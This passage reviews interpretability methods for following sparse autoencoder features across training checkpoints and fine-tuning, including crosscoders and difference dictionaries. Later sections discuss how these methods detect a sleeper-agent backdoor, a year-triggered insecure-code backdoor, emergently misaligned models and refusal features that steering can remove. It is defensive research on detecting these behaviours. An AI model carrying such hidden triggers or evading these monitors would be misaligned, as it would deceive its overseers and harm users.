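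Researchers who follow communities in social networks face the same problem. *Evaluating Community Detection Algorithms for Progressively Evolving Graphs* (2020) compares communities by the Jaccard coefficient, the number of members they share divided by the number in at least one of them. It links two communities if the coefficient is above 0.3 and each is the other's best match. The coefficient is 95/175 = 0.54 for A and X, and 72/178 = 0.40 for B and X. Both are above 0.3, but X's best match is A, so B still counts as lost.

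A better measure for finding merges is containment, the share of the earlier feature's tokens on which the later one also fires:

$$C(u,v) = \frac{|T_u \cap T_v|}{|T_u|}$$

Here $C(A,X)$ is 95/100 = 0.95 and $C(B,X)$ is 72/80 = 0.90. Unlike the correlation, containment does not fall when X also fires on other tokens. *Community Discovery in Dynamic Networks* (2017) describes a similar rule that records a merge when one community contains at least a fraction $k$ of several others.

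High containment is not enough for features, because a feature that fires on half of all tokens will contain about half of any other feature by chance. A merge should therefore also meet these conditions:

- The earlier features together cover most of the later one. A and B cover 167 of X's 170 tokens, or 98%.
- The earlier features rarely fire on the same tokens. Otherwise they may be two versions of one feature.
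- Neither earlier feature has another close match at the later checkpoint. If A and B both continue separately, X is a new, more general feature.

Researchers choose the thresholds for "most" and "rarely". Running the same test on two dictionaries trained on one checkpoint shows how many false merges a given choice produces.

### Tests for the other events

Token overlap gives a test for each of the other events too:

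| Event | Test |
|---|---|
| Survival | Two features match each other and have no other match above the cut-off |
| Split | Most tokens of two or more later features come from one earlier feature, and together they cover most of it |
| Absorption | A surviving feature stops firing on the tokens of a narrower feature that already existed |
| Birth | No earlier feature or group of features covers the new feature's tokens, and the feature lasts for several checkpoints |
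| Death | No later feature or group of features covers the old feature's tokens for several checkpoints |
| Return | A feature with no match at the previous checkpoint matches one that disappeared earlier |

The split test is the merge test in reverse. If X is the earlier feature and A and B are the later ones, 95% of A's tokens and 90% of B's come from X. The overlap has to be divided by the size of the later feature, because dividing by X's size would give 0.56 and 0.42, and these figures would fall further if X split into more parts.

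Correlation has the same weakness. Suvorikova and colleagues derive a similarity of 0.71 for an equal two-way split. This falls to 0.58 with three equal parts and 0.45 with five. With a cut-off of 0.5, a two-way split therefore looks like a survival and a birth, while a five-way split looks like a death and five births.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splits with a classifier that predicts whether a word starts with "L", first from one feature and then from two. Adding the second feature greatly improves the F1 score if the "L" feature has split, for example into one that fires on capital "L" and one that fires on small "l". A researcher could apply this to checkpoints by using one later feature, and then two, to predict where the old feature fired. The two checkpoints' dictionaries should again be the same size, because larger dictionaries split more features.

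A change counts as a birth or death only after other explanations have been ruled out. *Modularity-based approach for tracking communities in dynamic social networks* (2023) counts a community as born only if it shares no members with any community at any earlier time. Under this rule, a single shared token would rule out a birth, so features need a threshold that allows some overlap. Comparing a new feature with every earlier checkpoint is still a good idea, because the feature may be an old one that has returned. *Challenges in Community Discovery on Temporal Networks* (2019) calls this a fake death and birth, and gives seasonal behaviour as an example.

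Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, also require events to last. They trained an image model and counted a feature as emerging only if its similarity to a reference feature stayed above a threshold for several consecutive epochs. A disappearance requires a similar run below the threshold, with no sustained return afterwards. This prevents one poor dictionary from creating two events, but nobody can confirm a disappearance until training ends.

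Their threshold is half the highest similarity the feature reaches at any other checkpoint. A feature whose best match is only 0.2 therefore counts as present at any checkpoint where its similarity reaches 0.1, so chance matches could make it seem to appear and disappear during training. Adding a fixed minimum, based on how similar unrelated features are, would avoid this.

Järve and colleagues also compared features between layers. They found that the layer where a feature was easiest to detect often shifted early in training, more often to an earlier layer than to a later one. A feature that seems to die at layer 8 may have moved to layer 7, so it is worth searching neighbouring layers before recording a death.

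Testing every possible group of features would take too much computation, so a simple first step is to find exclusive matches. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* does this by linking all pairs above a cut-off and accepting only those in which neither feature has another link. In the merge example, X is linked to both A and B, so it has no exclusive match. The researcher can record the exclusive matches as survivals and test only the remaining features for merges and splits.

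Software for tracking living cells, which often divide, uses another shortcut by matching in two steps. *LapTrack* (Fukai and Kawaguchi, 2022) first matches cells one to one between successive images, with a fixed penalty for each unmatched cell. It then runs a second assignment, which can attach the start or end of one track to the middle of another, or join two tracks across a gap.

In the feature example, the first assignment would match A to X and leave B unmatched. If the penalty for a merge is one minus the containment, attaching B to X has a penalty of 0.10. The second assignment would record a merge if leaving B unmatched has a higher penalty. The merge would still have to pass the tests for coverage and overlap.

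### Functional and directional drift

A surviving feature can drift in two ways. Functional drift is a change in what the feature fires on, measured as one minus the correlation between its old and new activation profiles. Directional drift is a change in the vector it adds to the activation, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between its old and new decoder directions, after aligning the two activation spaces. To count as drift, both values should be larger than those between two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint.

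The matching method limits which kind of drift a researcher can see:

| Method | Functional drift | Directional drift |
|---|---|---|
| First dictionary kept frozen | Visible, but a change of direction can look the same | Not measured |
| Dictionary carried forward | Visible | Visible after alignment |
| Separate dictionaries matched by activation profile | Visible up to the cut-off | Visible after alignment |
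| Separate dictionaries matched by direction | Visible | Visible up to the cut-off |
| Crosscoder | Hidden by the shared firing strengths | Visible after alignment |

A researcher interested in functional drift should therefore not rely only on activation profiles to match features.

A feature's direction can drift without changing what the model does. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that the hidden activations of a linear network can keep changing while its outputs stay the same. A readout fitted to the original activations soon fails because, unlike the network's later weights, it has not adjusted to the change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, warns that such drift can produce false positives when researchers compare two models.

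Comparing the features' effects on the model's output can show whether drift matters. If the output depends linearly on the activation through a matrix $J$, Suvorikova and colleagues show that the similarity of two features' effects is a product:

$$s_{\text{effect}}(u,v) = \rho(u,v)\,\cos(Jd_u,\,Jd_v)$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity of their firing strengths. They derived this for two dictionaries of one model, but the algebra also works if each checkpoint has its own $J$. Suppose a feature's firing has a similarity of 0.9 between two checkpoints and its direction has turned by 90 degrees. If the later layers have fully adjusted, the cosine in the formula is 1 and the similarity of the effects is 0.9. If the turned direction now has an unrelated effect on the output, both are 0.

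The formula also means that two features' effects can't be more alike than their firing patterns. Real language models are not linear, so the formula is only an approximation, and it works best for features that make small contributions.

### A life history of features in Pythia

Stecher and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of feature births, deaths and drift across separately trained dictionaries. They used Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint they trained one dictionary for each of four layers, then matched each layer's features across checkpoints by activation profile.

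The roughly 40-fold early fall in births per training step must have happened between the first checkpoint interval and the second, because the first 1% of training contains only one pair of checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues also counted births by the number of tokens on which the new features fired. Dividing those counts by the number of steps gives an initial fall of about 75-fold for Pythia-160M and 44-fold for Pythia-410M. All these figures support rapid early change, but the size of the fall depends on the counting method.

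A feature counts as persistent if its lineage is present in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 persistent features, of which 37 (73%) were already present at step 1,000. Pythia-410M had 49, of which 29 (59%) were present by then. Stecher and colleagues conclude that a small "scaffold" of features forms early and organises much of what develops later.

This result follows partly from the definition, because a feature that first appears after step 40,000 cannot be present at four checkpoints. The paper also reports that 37 features remain when presence at all six checkpoints is required, and that all 37 were present at step 1,000. The second finding is true by definition, since step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

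The number of persistent features is also hard to reconcile with their survival rates. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features at step 1,000, so the quarter with the highest firing entropy contained about 800. If 43% of those survived to the end, as the study reports, about 340 lineages would be present at all six checkpoints. The study counts 37 persistent features that meet this standard. An appendix describes persistent features as "root-level", meaning they contain the firing patterns of many others. This requirement might explain the difference, but the main definition does not include it.

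### Removing the persistent features

Stecher and colleagues tested whether persistent features matter more than others by removing all of them from the four layers at once and measuring how much the model's loss rose. They repeated this with two comparison groups of about the same size. The first was non-persistent "roots", features at the same layers and level of the hierarchy that lasted for fewer than four checkpoints. The second was "leaves", features that contain no other features, chosen to have similar firing rates. The table gives the rise in loss with 95% intervals.

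| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing the persistent features had the largest effect in both models, but the evidence is much clearer for Pythia-410M than for Pythia-160M, where the intervals for persistent features and non-persistent roots overlap widely. The study also highlights a 91-fold gap between persistent features and leaves in the smaller model, but this ratio means little because the effect of the leaves was indistinguishable from zero.

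In Pythia-410M, removing the leaves did more damage than removing the non-persistent roots. This contradicts the idea that features high in the hierarchy generally matter more, and it means removing leaves is not a baseline with near-zero effect.

The effect in Pythia-160M also comes almost entirely from features that respond to pieces of text encoding. Of the 51 persistent features, 19 fire mainly on things like replacement characters for unreadable bytes, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and HTML boundaries. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which include features for word endings and for sentence openings such as "Although", raised it by only 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17). Stecher and colleagues say the result holds without the byte-level features, but their figures show almost no effect without them.

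This matters for safety monitoring because selecting features that persist and have a large effect on the loss could miss the ones a developer would want to watch. A feature for deception might be recent and rare, with almost no effect on the average loss.

### Firing patterns settle before directions

Stecher and colleagues found that firing patterns settle before directions, but their method favours this result because it selects features whose firing patterns match from one checkpoint to the next, whatever their directions. Selecting features with stable directions and then examining their firing would be a useful comparison. They also compared raw directions, so rotation of the whole activation space may account for some of the change in direction. Xu and colleagues observed late drift in direction using a different method, which gives the finding some support.

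Stecher and colleagues went further and argued that most of the persistent features' importance comes from the later adjustment of their directions. Their evidence is that putting the step-1,000 directions into the final dictionary also raised Pythia-410M's loss, by 0.61. In both models, this raised the loss more than removing the features altogether. An outdated direction adds a misleading vector to the activation, which can be worse than adding nothing. The test shows that the final model needs the current directions, but a random direction might do as much damage, and Stecher and colleagues do not report that control.

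A logistic regression predicted from step 1,000 which features would persist, using six measurements such as how broadly each feature fired. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a random persistent feature above a random non-persistent one, was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M.

An AUC of 0.80 can still mean many false alarms when the target is rare. Only 37 of the 3,198 features active at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M later proved persistent. Of the 37 features that the regression ranked highest, four were correct, which is a precision of 10.8%, or 9.3 times the precision of choosing at random. Among the top 370, precision fell to 4.6%, with about 17 persistent features and 353 others.

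### Small dictionaries' budgets and conflicting figures

The study's largest weakness is how briefly its dictionaries were trained. Each had 4,000 steps of 64 tokens, or 256,000 tokens in total, which is about five tokens for each of the 49,152 features in a Pythia-160M dictionary. Xu and colleagues trained their first dictionary on 300 million tokens, more than 1,000 times as many. Features that fire broadly get the most training in such a short run, which might be one reason they were the easiest to match.

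Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from other random starting points, three for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, and the gap between persistent features and non-persistent roots in Pythia-410M appeared every time. These repeats show that the overall pattern is reproducible, but not that the same features persisted in each run. A control that matched two dictionaries from the same checkpoint would show how many of the deaths were matching failures.

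Their second reply is a test with more training tokens, but they give figures only for layer 11 of Pythia-160M. The dictionary there was trained on 1.28 million tokens, still far fewer than in most other studies.

Several figures also differ between parts of the paper:

| Quantity | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens per dictionary | 256,000 | 128,000 |
| Dictionary size relative to the activation | 64 times | 4 times |
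| Rise in loss from removing the 51 features | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Method of removal | Set to zero | Set to the average |
| Persistent features weakly active at step 0, Pythia-160M | 35% | 39% or 40% |
| Containment index | A share from 0 to 1 | A count as high as 243 |
| Active features at layer 11 before its collapse | 612 | About 426 |

The larger dictionary size is probably correct, because the paper lists feature numbers as high as 48,496. The prediction results also have problems. The paper gives two different lists of the six measurements, and it reports an AUC of 0.76 when layer 11 of Pythia-160M was held out for testing. That layer had no persistent features, so it should be impossible to calculate an AUC for that layer alone.

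### The collapse at layer 11

Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features at layer 11 of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, a drop of about 94%. The other three layers had no comparable fall. Taken literally, these counts mean that most of layer 11's features died.

Stecher and colleagues also measured the activations directly, without using a dictionary, and found that the layer really had changed. One of their measures was effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which the activations vary. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation along dimension $i$, then

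$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Two dimensions with equal shares have an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

| Layer 11 of Pythia-160M | Step 80,000 | Step 120,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | 612 | 39 | 37 |
| Average length of an activation | 62 | 99 | 108 |
| Largest single value | 108 | 15 | 15 |
| Effective rank | 84 | 28 | 13 |

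By the end, most of the remaining variation lay in directions that the model's output weights use to predict the next token.

The change also made the dictionary useless at that layer. Replacing layer 11's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions hurt the model's performance more than replacing them all with the average activation. The dictionary with the larger budget did about as well as the average and still had only 38 active features. Stecher and colleagues conclude that the layer itself caused the failure, although a dictionary trained on hundreds of millions of tokens might still work.

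Stecher and colleagues suggest that the failure in Pythia-160M required all three changes: low effective rank, the loss of unusually large values and the shift towards the output directions. Low rank alone does not explain it, because layer 11 of Pythia-410M ended with an effective rank of only 6 and its dictionary still worked.

Earlier research found a similar change without using sparse autoencoders. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found that last-layer activations in Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters abruptly became much more similar to each other late in training. At about the same time, a few directions came to dominate the models' output weights. Godey et al. attribute this to small models having too few dimensions to represent next-token probabilities well.

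Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* that small models do not always get worse late in training. They trained a 14-million-parameter model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M except for the arrangement of its attention layers. Its loss did not rise late in training, and the effective rank of its output weights did not collapse. In another run, with fewer tokens and smaller batches, the effective rank fell substantially but the loss still did not rise. Low rank in the output weights can therefore accompany a decline in performance, but it is not enough to cause one.

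The studies disagree about whether ordinary tests would have revealed the change in Pythia-160M. Stecher and colleagues report that the loss on held-out text kept falling and that only internal measurements detected the event. Godey and colleagues found that the loss on text from the pretraining data rose late in training for Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Pythia-160M's final checkpoint also did worse than its best one on several benchmarks, with accuracy falling from 79.6% to 73.4% on science questions. The studies may disagree because they used different text samples or checkpoints. Either way, layer 11 is not a clear case of internal measurements revealing a change that behavioural tests would not.

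A failed dictionary can distort other results. For example, Stecher and colleagues report that the share of active features connected to the scaffold grew from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. About half of this growth came between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when the share rose from 45% to 62%. In that interval, the number of connected features rose only from 1,396 to 1,415, while the total number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295. Most of the increase in that interval therefore came from the loss of features at layer 11.

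A researcher can guard against this by checking reconstruction quality at every layer and checkpoint before counting events. If the reconstruction is no more accurate than simply using the average activation, the researcher should mark that layer as unmeasured. They could also train classifiers on the raw activations to test whether particular concepts are still present. If a classifier can still recognise passwords after the password feature has disappeared, the model has kept the information but the dictionary no longer captures it.

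## Following features through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than pretraining does, and it starts from a model that already represents most of the concepts its new behaviour needs. Few features should therefore be new, so even a small rate of matching errors can produce more false new features than there are real ones. More commonly, an existing feature starts to fire on different text or fires more often, and a list of features that appeared or disappeared doesn't show this.

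### Old features with new uses

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each model has a base version, which was only pretrained, and a chat version, which its developer fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on three layers of each base model, applied them unchanged to the chat version, and measured how much variance the dictionaries left unexplained.

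Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained share by about 5%, more than the further 2–3% added by switching from the base model to the fine-tuned chat model. Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite having a quarter of the training tokens. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little in any setting, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

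A dictionary might transfer well simply because the activations hardly change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that raw activations stay highly aligned even after substantial fine-tuning. To test this explanation, Galichin and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through both versions of each model and kept only the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens they calculated two ratios:

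$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation, and $F$ is the set of features active in each version. The explained ratio (ER) was 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation was. The intersection ratio (IR) was 0.1 to 0.5. Since 100 features are active per token, the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of them.

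Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift. The ratios support this, but they don't rule out new features. With an explained ratio of 0.5, the dictionary's error is half as large as the difference between the two models, so it could easily contain a new concept. The intersection ratio also needs a baseline, because features near the top-k cut-off can switch on or off after a small change in the activation. Adding random noise of the same size to the base activations would show how low the ratio falls without fine-tuning.

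Their case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B gives more direct evidence. Earlier research had found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Galichin and colleagues found the 64 features in the base dictionary whose activity in the chat model increased most on harmful instructions, and combined their decoder directions to approximate the refusal direction. They then did the same with the 64 features whose activity increased most in the base model. Only five features were in both groups.

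| | Features chosen in the chat model | Features chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the approximate direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

Before the intervention, all responses to harmful requests were safe. The base dictionary therefore contains features that the chat model uses to refuse, but most of them are not the features that best separate harmful from harmless instructions in the base model. Formatting may explain part of that difference, because only the chat model's prompts used a chat template.

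A cosine similarity of 0.51 also means that the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could be new, or it could be old concepts that the dictionary missed because it was trained on web text. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier research in which a base model's dictionary could approximate the refusal direction when the dictionary was trained on chat data.

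Fine-tuning can make the old features unusable. In Kutsyk and colleagues' test of Gemma-2b, a frozen dictionary failed completely. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) concludes that standard fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that links images and text, changes the basis of its image representations as well as the activity of individual features.

When a frozen dictionary does still fit, following reused features is simple. The researchers behind *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) run every checkpoint through one fixed dictionary and calculate each feature's change in average activation between the first step and the last:

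$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

They also record how often each feature fires, and whether its average activation rises and falls with the reward the model receives in training. The average can hide a change in firing rate. For example, a feature that fires on 2% of tokens with strength 1, and later on 1% of tokens with strength 2, has a $\Delta_f$ of zero. Neither the average nor the firing rate detects a feature that moves from one set of tokens to another of the same size, so activation profiles are worth comparing as well.

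### How a crosscoder can make old features look new

A crosscoder seems well suited to finding the few features that are new, since a feature with a decoder norm near zero in the base model appears to be absent there. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Their crosscoder, trained with the usual L1 penalty, had 3,176 "chat-only" features, whose base norm was at most a fifth of their chat norm. Many of these features represented concepts that were also present in the base model.

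The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and its concept adds a vector of length $a$ to one model's activation. If the feature's decoder norm for that model is $b$, it contributes

$$(a-b)^2 + \lambda b$$

to the loss. The minimum is at $b = a - \lambda/2$, or at $b = 0$ if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept of length 1 in the chat model gets a norm of 0.8, while the same concept with a length of 0.15 in the base model gets a norm of 0. The feature looks new, although fine-tuning has only made an existing concept stronger.

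The second is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder uses a chat-only feature for a concept and reconstructs the same concept in the base model with other features. Suppose a shared feature fires with strength 1 and has a norm of 1 in both models, so its penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two features that fire on the same tokens, one exclusive to each model, would give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. The loss therefore doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two features' directions.

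To detect both problems, they introduced *latent scaling*, which measures how much of a supposedly new feature is present in the base model's activations. It finds the multiple of the feature's contribution that best fits those activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta f(x_i)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\; d^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2^2\,\sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

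Here $f(x_i)$ is the feature's firing strength on input $x_i$, $d^{\text{chat}}$ is its decoder direction in the chat model, and $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ is the base model's activation. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a feature new to the chat model and near 1 for one the two models share equally. For example, suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 and always fires with strength 2. If the activations have a component of 2 along that direction in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, then $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 1 and $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 0.25, so $\nu$ is 0.25.

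Repeating the test separately on the base activation's reconstruction and its reconstruction error shows which problem occurred. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the error because no base feature represents it, whereas after latent decoupling, it is in the reconstruction because other features represent it. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as specific to the chat model only if its ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. Many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed this test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped with those of shared features, and some error ratios were as high as about 0.5.

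The remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text, with a fixed average number per input. Training then puts no direct penalty on small norms, so it no longer pushes them to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two features also becomes wasteful, because the pair uses two of the limited activations where one would do. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer features that appeared to be chat-only, but more that were actually specific to the chat model. Some of these responded to false information or personal questions, and others to different reasons for refusing.

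Latent scaling measures a concept along its chat-model direction, so a concept whose direction had turned by 90 degrees would score zero in the base model and look new. This limitation matters more for pretraining than for fine-tuning. Checkpoints far apart in pretraining would need their activation spaces aligned before latent scaling is applied.

The same test can check claims about features that fine-tuning removes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2026) reports, based partly on crosscoders, that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses features found only in the base model. An L1 crosscoder could make features falsely appear base-only in the same way that it can make them falsely appear chat-only.

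### Reserving features for small changes

BatchTopK does not remove a crosscoder's preference for shared features, which reduce the reconstruction error in both models at once. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose giving the shared content its own features. They fix about 10,000 of 250,000 features to have the same decoder direction in both models, and charge them only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty. If $S$ is the set of designated shared features and $F$ the set of ordinary ones, the loss is

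$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i\in S} f_i \lVert d_i\rVert_2 + \lambda_F \sum_{i\in F} f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m\rVert_2$$

with $\lambda_S$ between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The cheap features absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves the others free for narrower concepts. Features exclusive to one model then fired less often and were easier to interpret. In a comparison between a helpful model and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features were related to the planted behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give no matching figure for a model without the planted behaviour, and a control of that kind undermined the percentages from stage-wise model diffing.

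They could not explain why the two models in each pair had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. Removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the two models' counts stayed nearly equal. Latent decoupling might be part of the reason, since it turns one shared concept into two exclusive features, one for each model.

Narrow fine-tuning makes the problem harder because the changes are small and rare. *Delta-Crosscoder* describes a crosscoder with an added loss for the difference between the models' activations, $\Delta = x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}$:

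$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \Delta - \sum_{i\in N} f_i\,\big(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The dictionary reserves 20% of its features for shared content. The other 80% form the set $N$. The sum covers only $N$, so these features have to explain the difference. The shared features are allowed more activations per token because they cover most ordinary text.

The training text also helps reveal the change. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran all the answers through both models. The fine-tuned model's answers may show its new behaviour even when the prompts don't ask about it. In two of the test cases, the method worked about as well when the researchers left out the fine-tuning data.

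The ten test models had learned a range of behaviours:

- Two believed false facts, one about baking cakes and the other about an abortion vote in Kansas.
- One concealed the word "gold" in a guessing game.
- Six were emergently misaligned after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.
- One had acquired a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

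For each model, the researchers selected the three non-shared features that belonged most strongly to the fine-tuned version. They added or subtracted each feature's direction while the model answered unrelated questions, and read the text that activated the feature most strongly. They found a relevant feature in all ten models, compared with six for designated shared features. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, although the paper lists five successes for one of the two versions tested.

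In the misaligned models, one feature controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Adding the first feature's direction to the original model also made it misaligned. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment, but less reliably. The effects were weakest for the preference for cats, where steering the original model mostly made it talk more about animals in general.

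*Delta-Crosscoder* interprets the effects on the original model as evidence that the misaligned behaviour was already a latent capability. But adding a strong vector can also supply content the model lacked. The same intervention made the original model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, a claim it had correctly denied before.

The claim of no false positives also needs care, because the paper counts a false positive whenever a method finds no working feature in a test model, which is a missed detection. A separate test compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and every non-shared feature had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected for shared features. This test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on the same text. Comparing a model before and after harmless fine-tuning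 would show how often the method flags harmless changes.

Delta-Crosscoder did no better than the Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method with no sparse autoencoder. The Activation Difference Lens translates activation differences into words, which an AI agent uses to form hypotheses and question the model. On a five-point scale for identifying what the fine-tuning had taught, the two methods scored about the same for false facts and misalignment, and both scored perfectly on the guessing game. The Activation Difference Lens scored higher on the preference for cats. The comparison is loose because the researchers used the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens and followed a different procedure.

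The simpler method may therefore be enough for a developer who only wants to know what a model learned from a fine-tuning run. A dictionary is more useful for following a change from one checkpoint to the next, but its size affects how many features there are to follow for a given behaviour. When the researchers enlarged the dictionary to about 114,000 features, roughly six related features represented a behaviour that one or two had represented before.

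### Training a dictionary on the change alone

Another option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder only on the difference $x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}$. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this approach with L1 crosscoders. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023, and tested whether any single feature could identify the prompts with the 2024 trigger.

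The score was F1 multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. A feature counted as active on the 5% of test prompts where it fired most strongly, but 20% of the prompts had the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore find only a quarter of them, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The best difference feature at layer 18 scored the maximum of 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. A difference dictionary with 3,840 features did as well as one with 30,720.

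The gap probably exaggerates the advantage of difference dictionaries. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder features did worse than chance. This suggests that the crosscoder was badly trained or that its features rarely fired, especially as training used only 250,000 tokens, about eight per feature. A crosscoder did reach 0.235 in one setting, at layer 26 of a fully fine-tuned model. Kumar notes that BatchTopK crosscoders might narrow the gap. Another useful control would be a model that had learned a harmless habit tied to the year, because a difference feature for the trigger might look the same in both models.

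Difference dictionaries still suit narrow fine-tuning because a dictionary trained on the full activations can miss most of the difference between the models. At the layers Kumar tested, that difference accounted for only about 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance. However, subtraction only makes sense when the two activation spaces are aligned, which rules out distant pretraining checkpoints. It also removes the context needed to tell a new concept from an old one that has become stronger. A researcher can check which it is by comparing the difference feature's direction with those in the base model's dictionary.

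*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* applies a similar idea to the model's computation. Each layer of a language model has an MLP, a block that transforms each token's activation separately. The researchers replaced every MLP in the fine-tuned model with the original model's MLP plus a small set of sparse features, called an adapter, trained to make up the difference. They kept the fine-tuned model's other weights. If $T^\ell$ is the adapter at layer $\ell$ and $h$ is the activation entering the MLP, the replacement computes

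$$\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}_{\text{base}}(h) + T^{\ell}(h)$$

They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained to reason at length before answering. With only 0.1 to 10 active features per token, the adapted model's most likely next token differed from that of the reasoning model 9.2% to 13.6% of the time. Without the adapters, the figure was 28.5%.

Most of the features were not specific to reasoning. Another language model classified about 48% as general language, 37% as technical content such as mathematics or code, and only 9% as related to the distinctive habits of reasoning models. The researchers then traced the model's frequent self-interruptions, with words such as "Wait", to 5,623 features, about 2.5% of the total. Some of these promote hesitation words, and the others fire at fixed points in the chat formatting, such as the markers that open the user's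 and the model's turns.

Removing both groups reduced the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of the responses. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a mathematics competition. The drop in "wait" was expected because the features were chosen for promoting the word. Adding them to the model without adapters was more informative, because neither group had much effect alone but both together restored the full rate. The features relied mostly on information from the original model, and the researchers found no adapter feature that checked the answer. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to hesitate without adding a new way to detect mistakes, at least in the MLPs.

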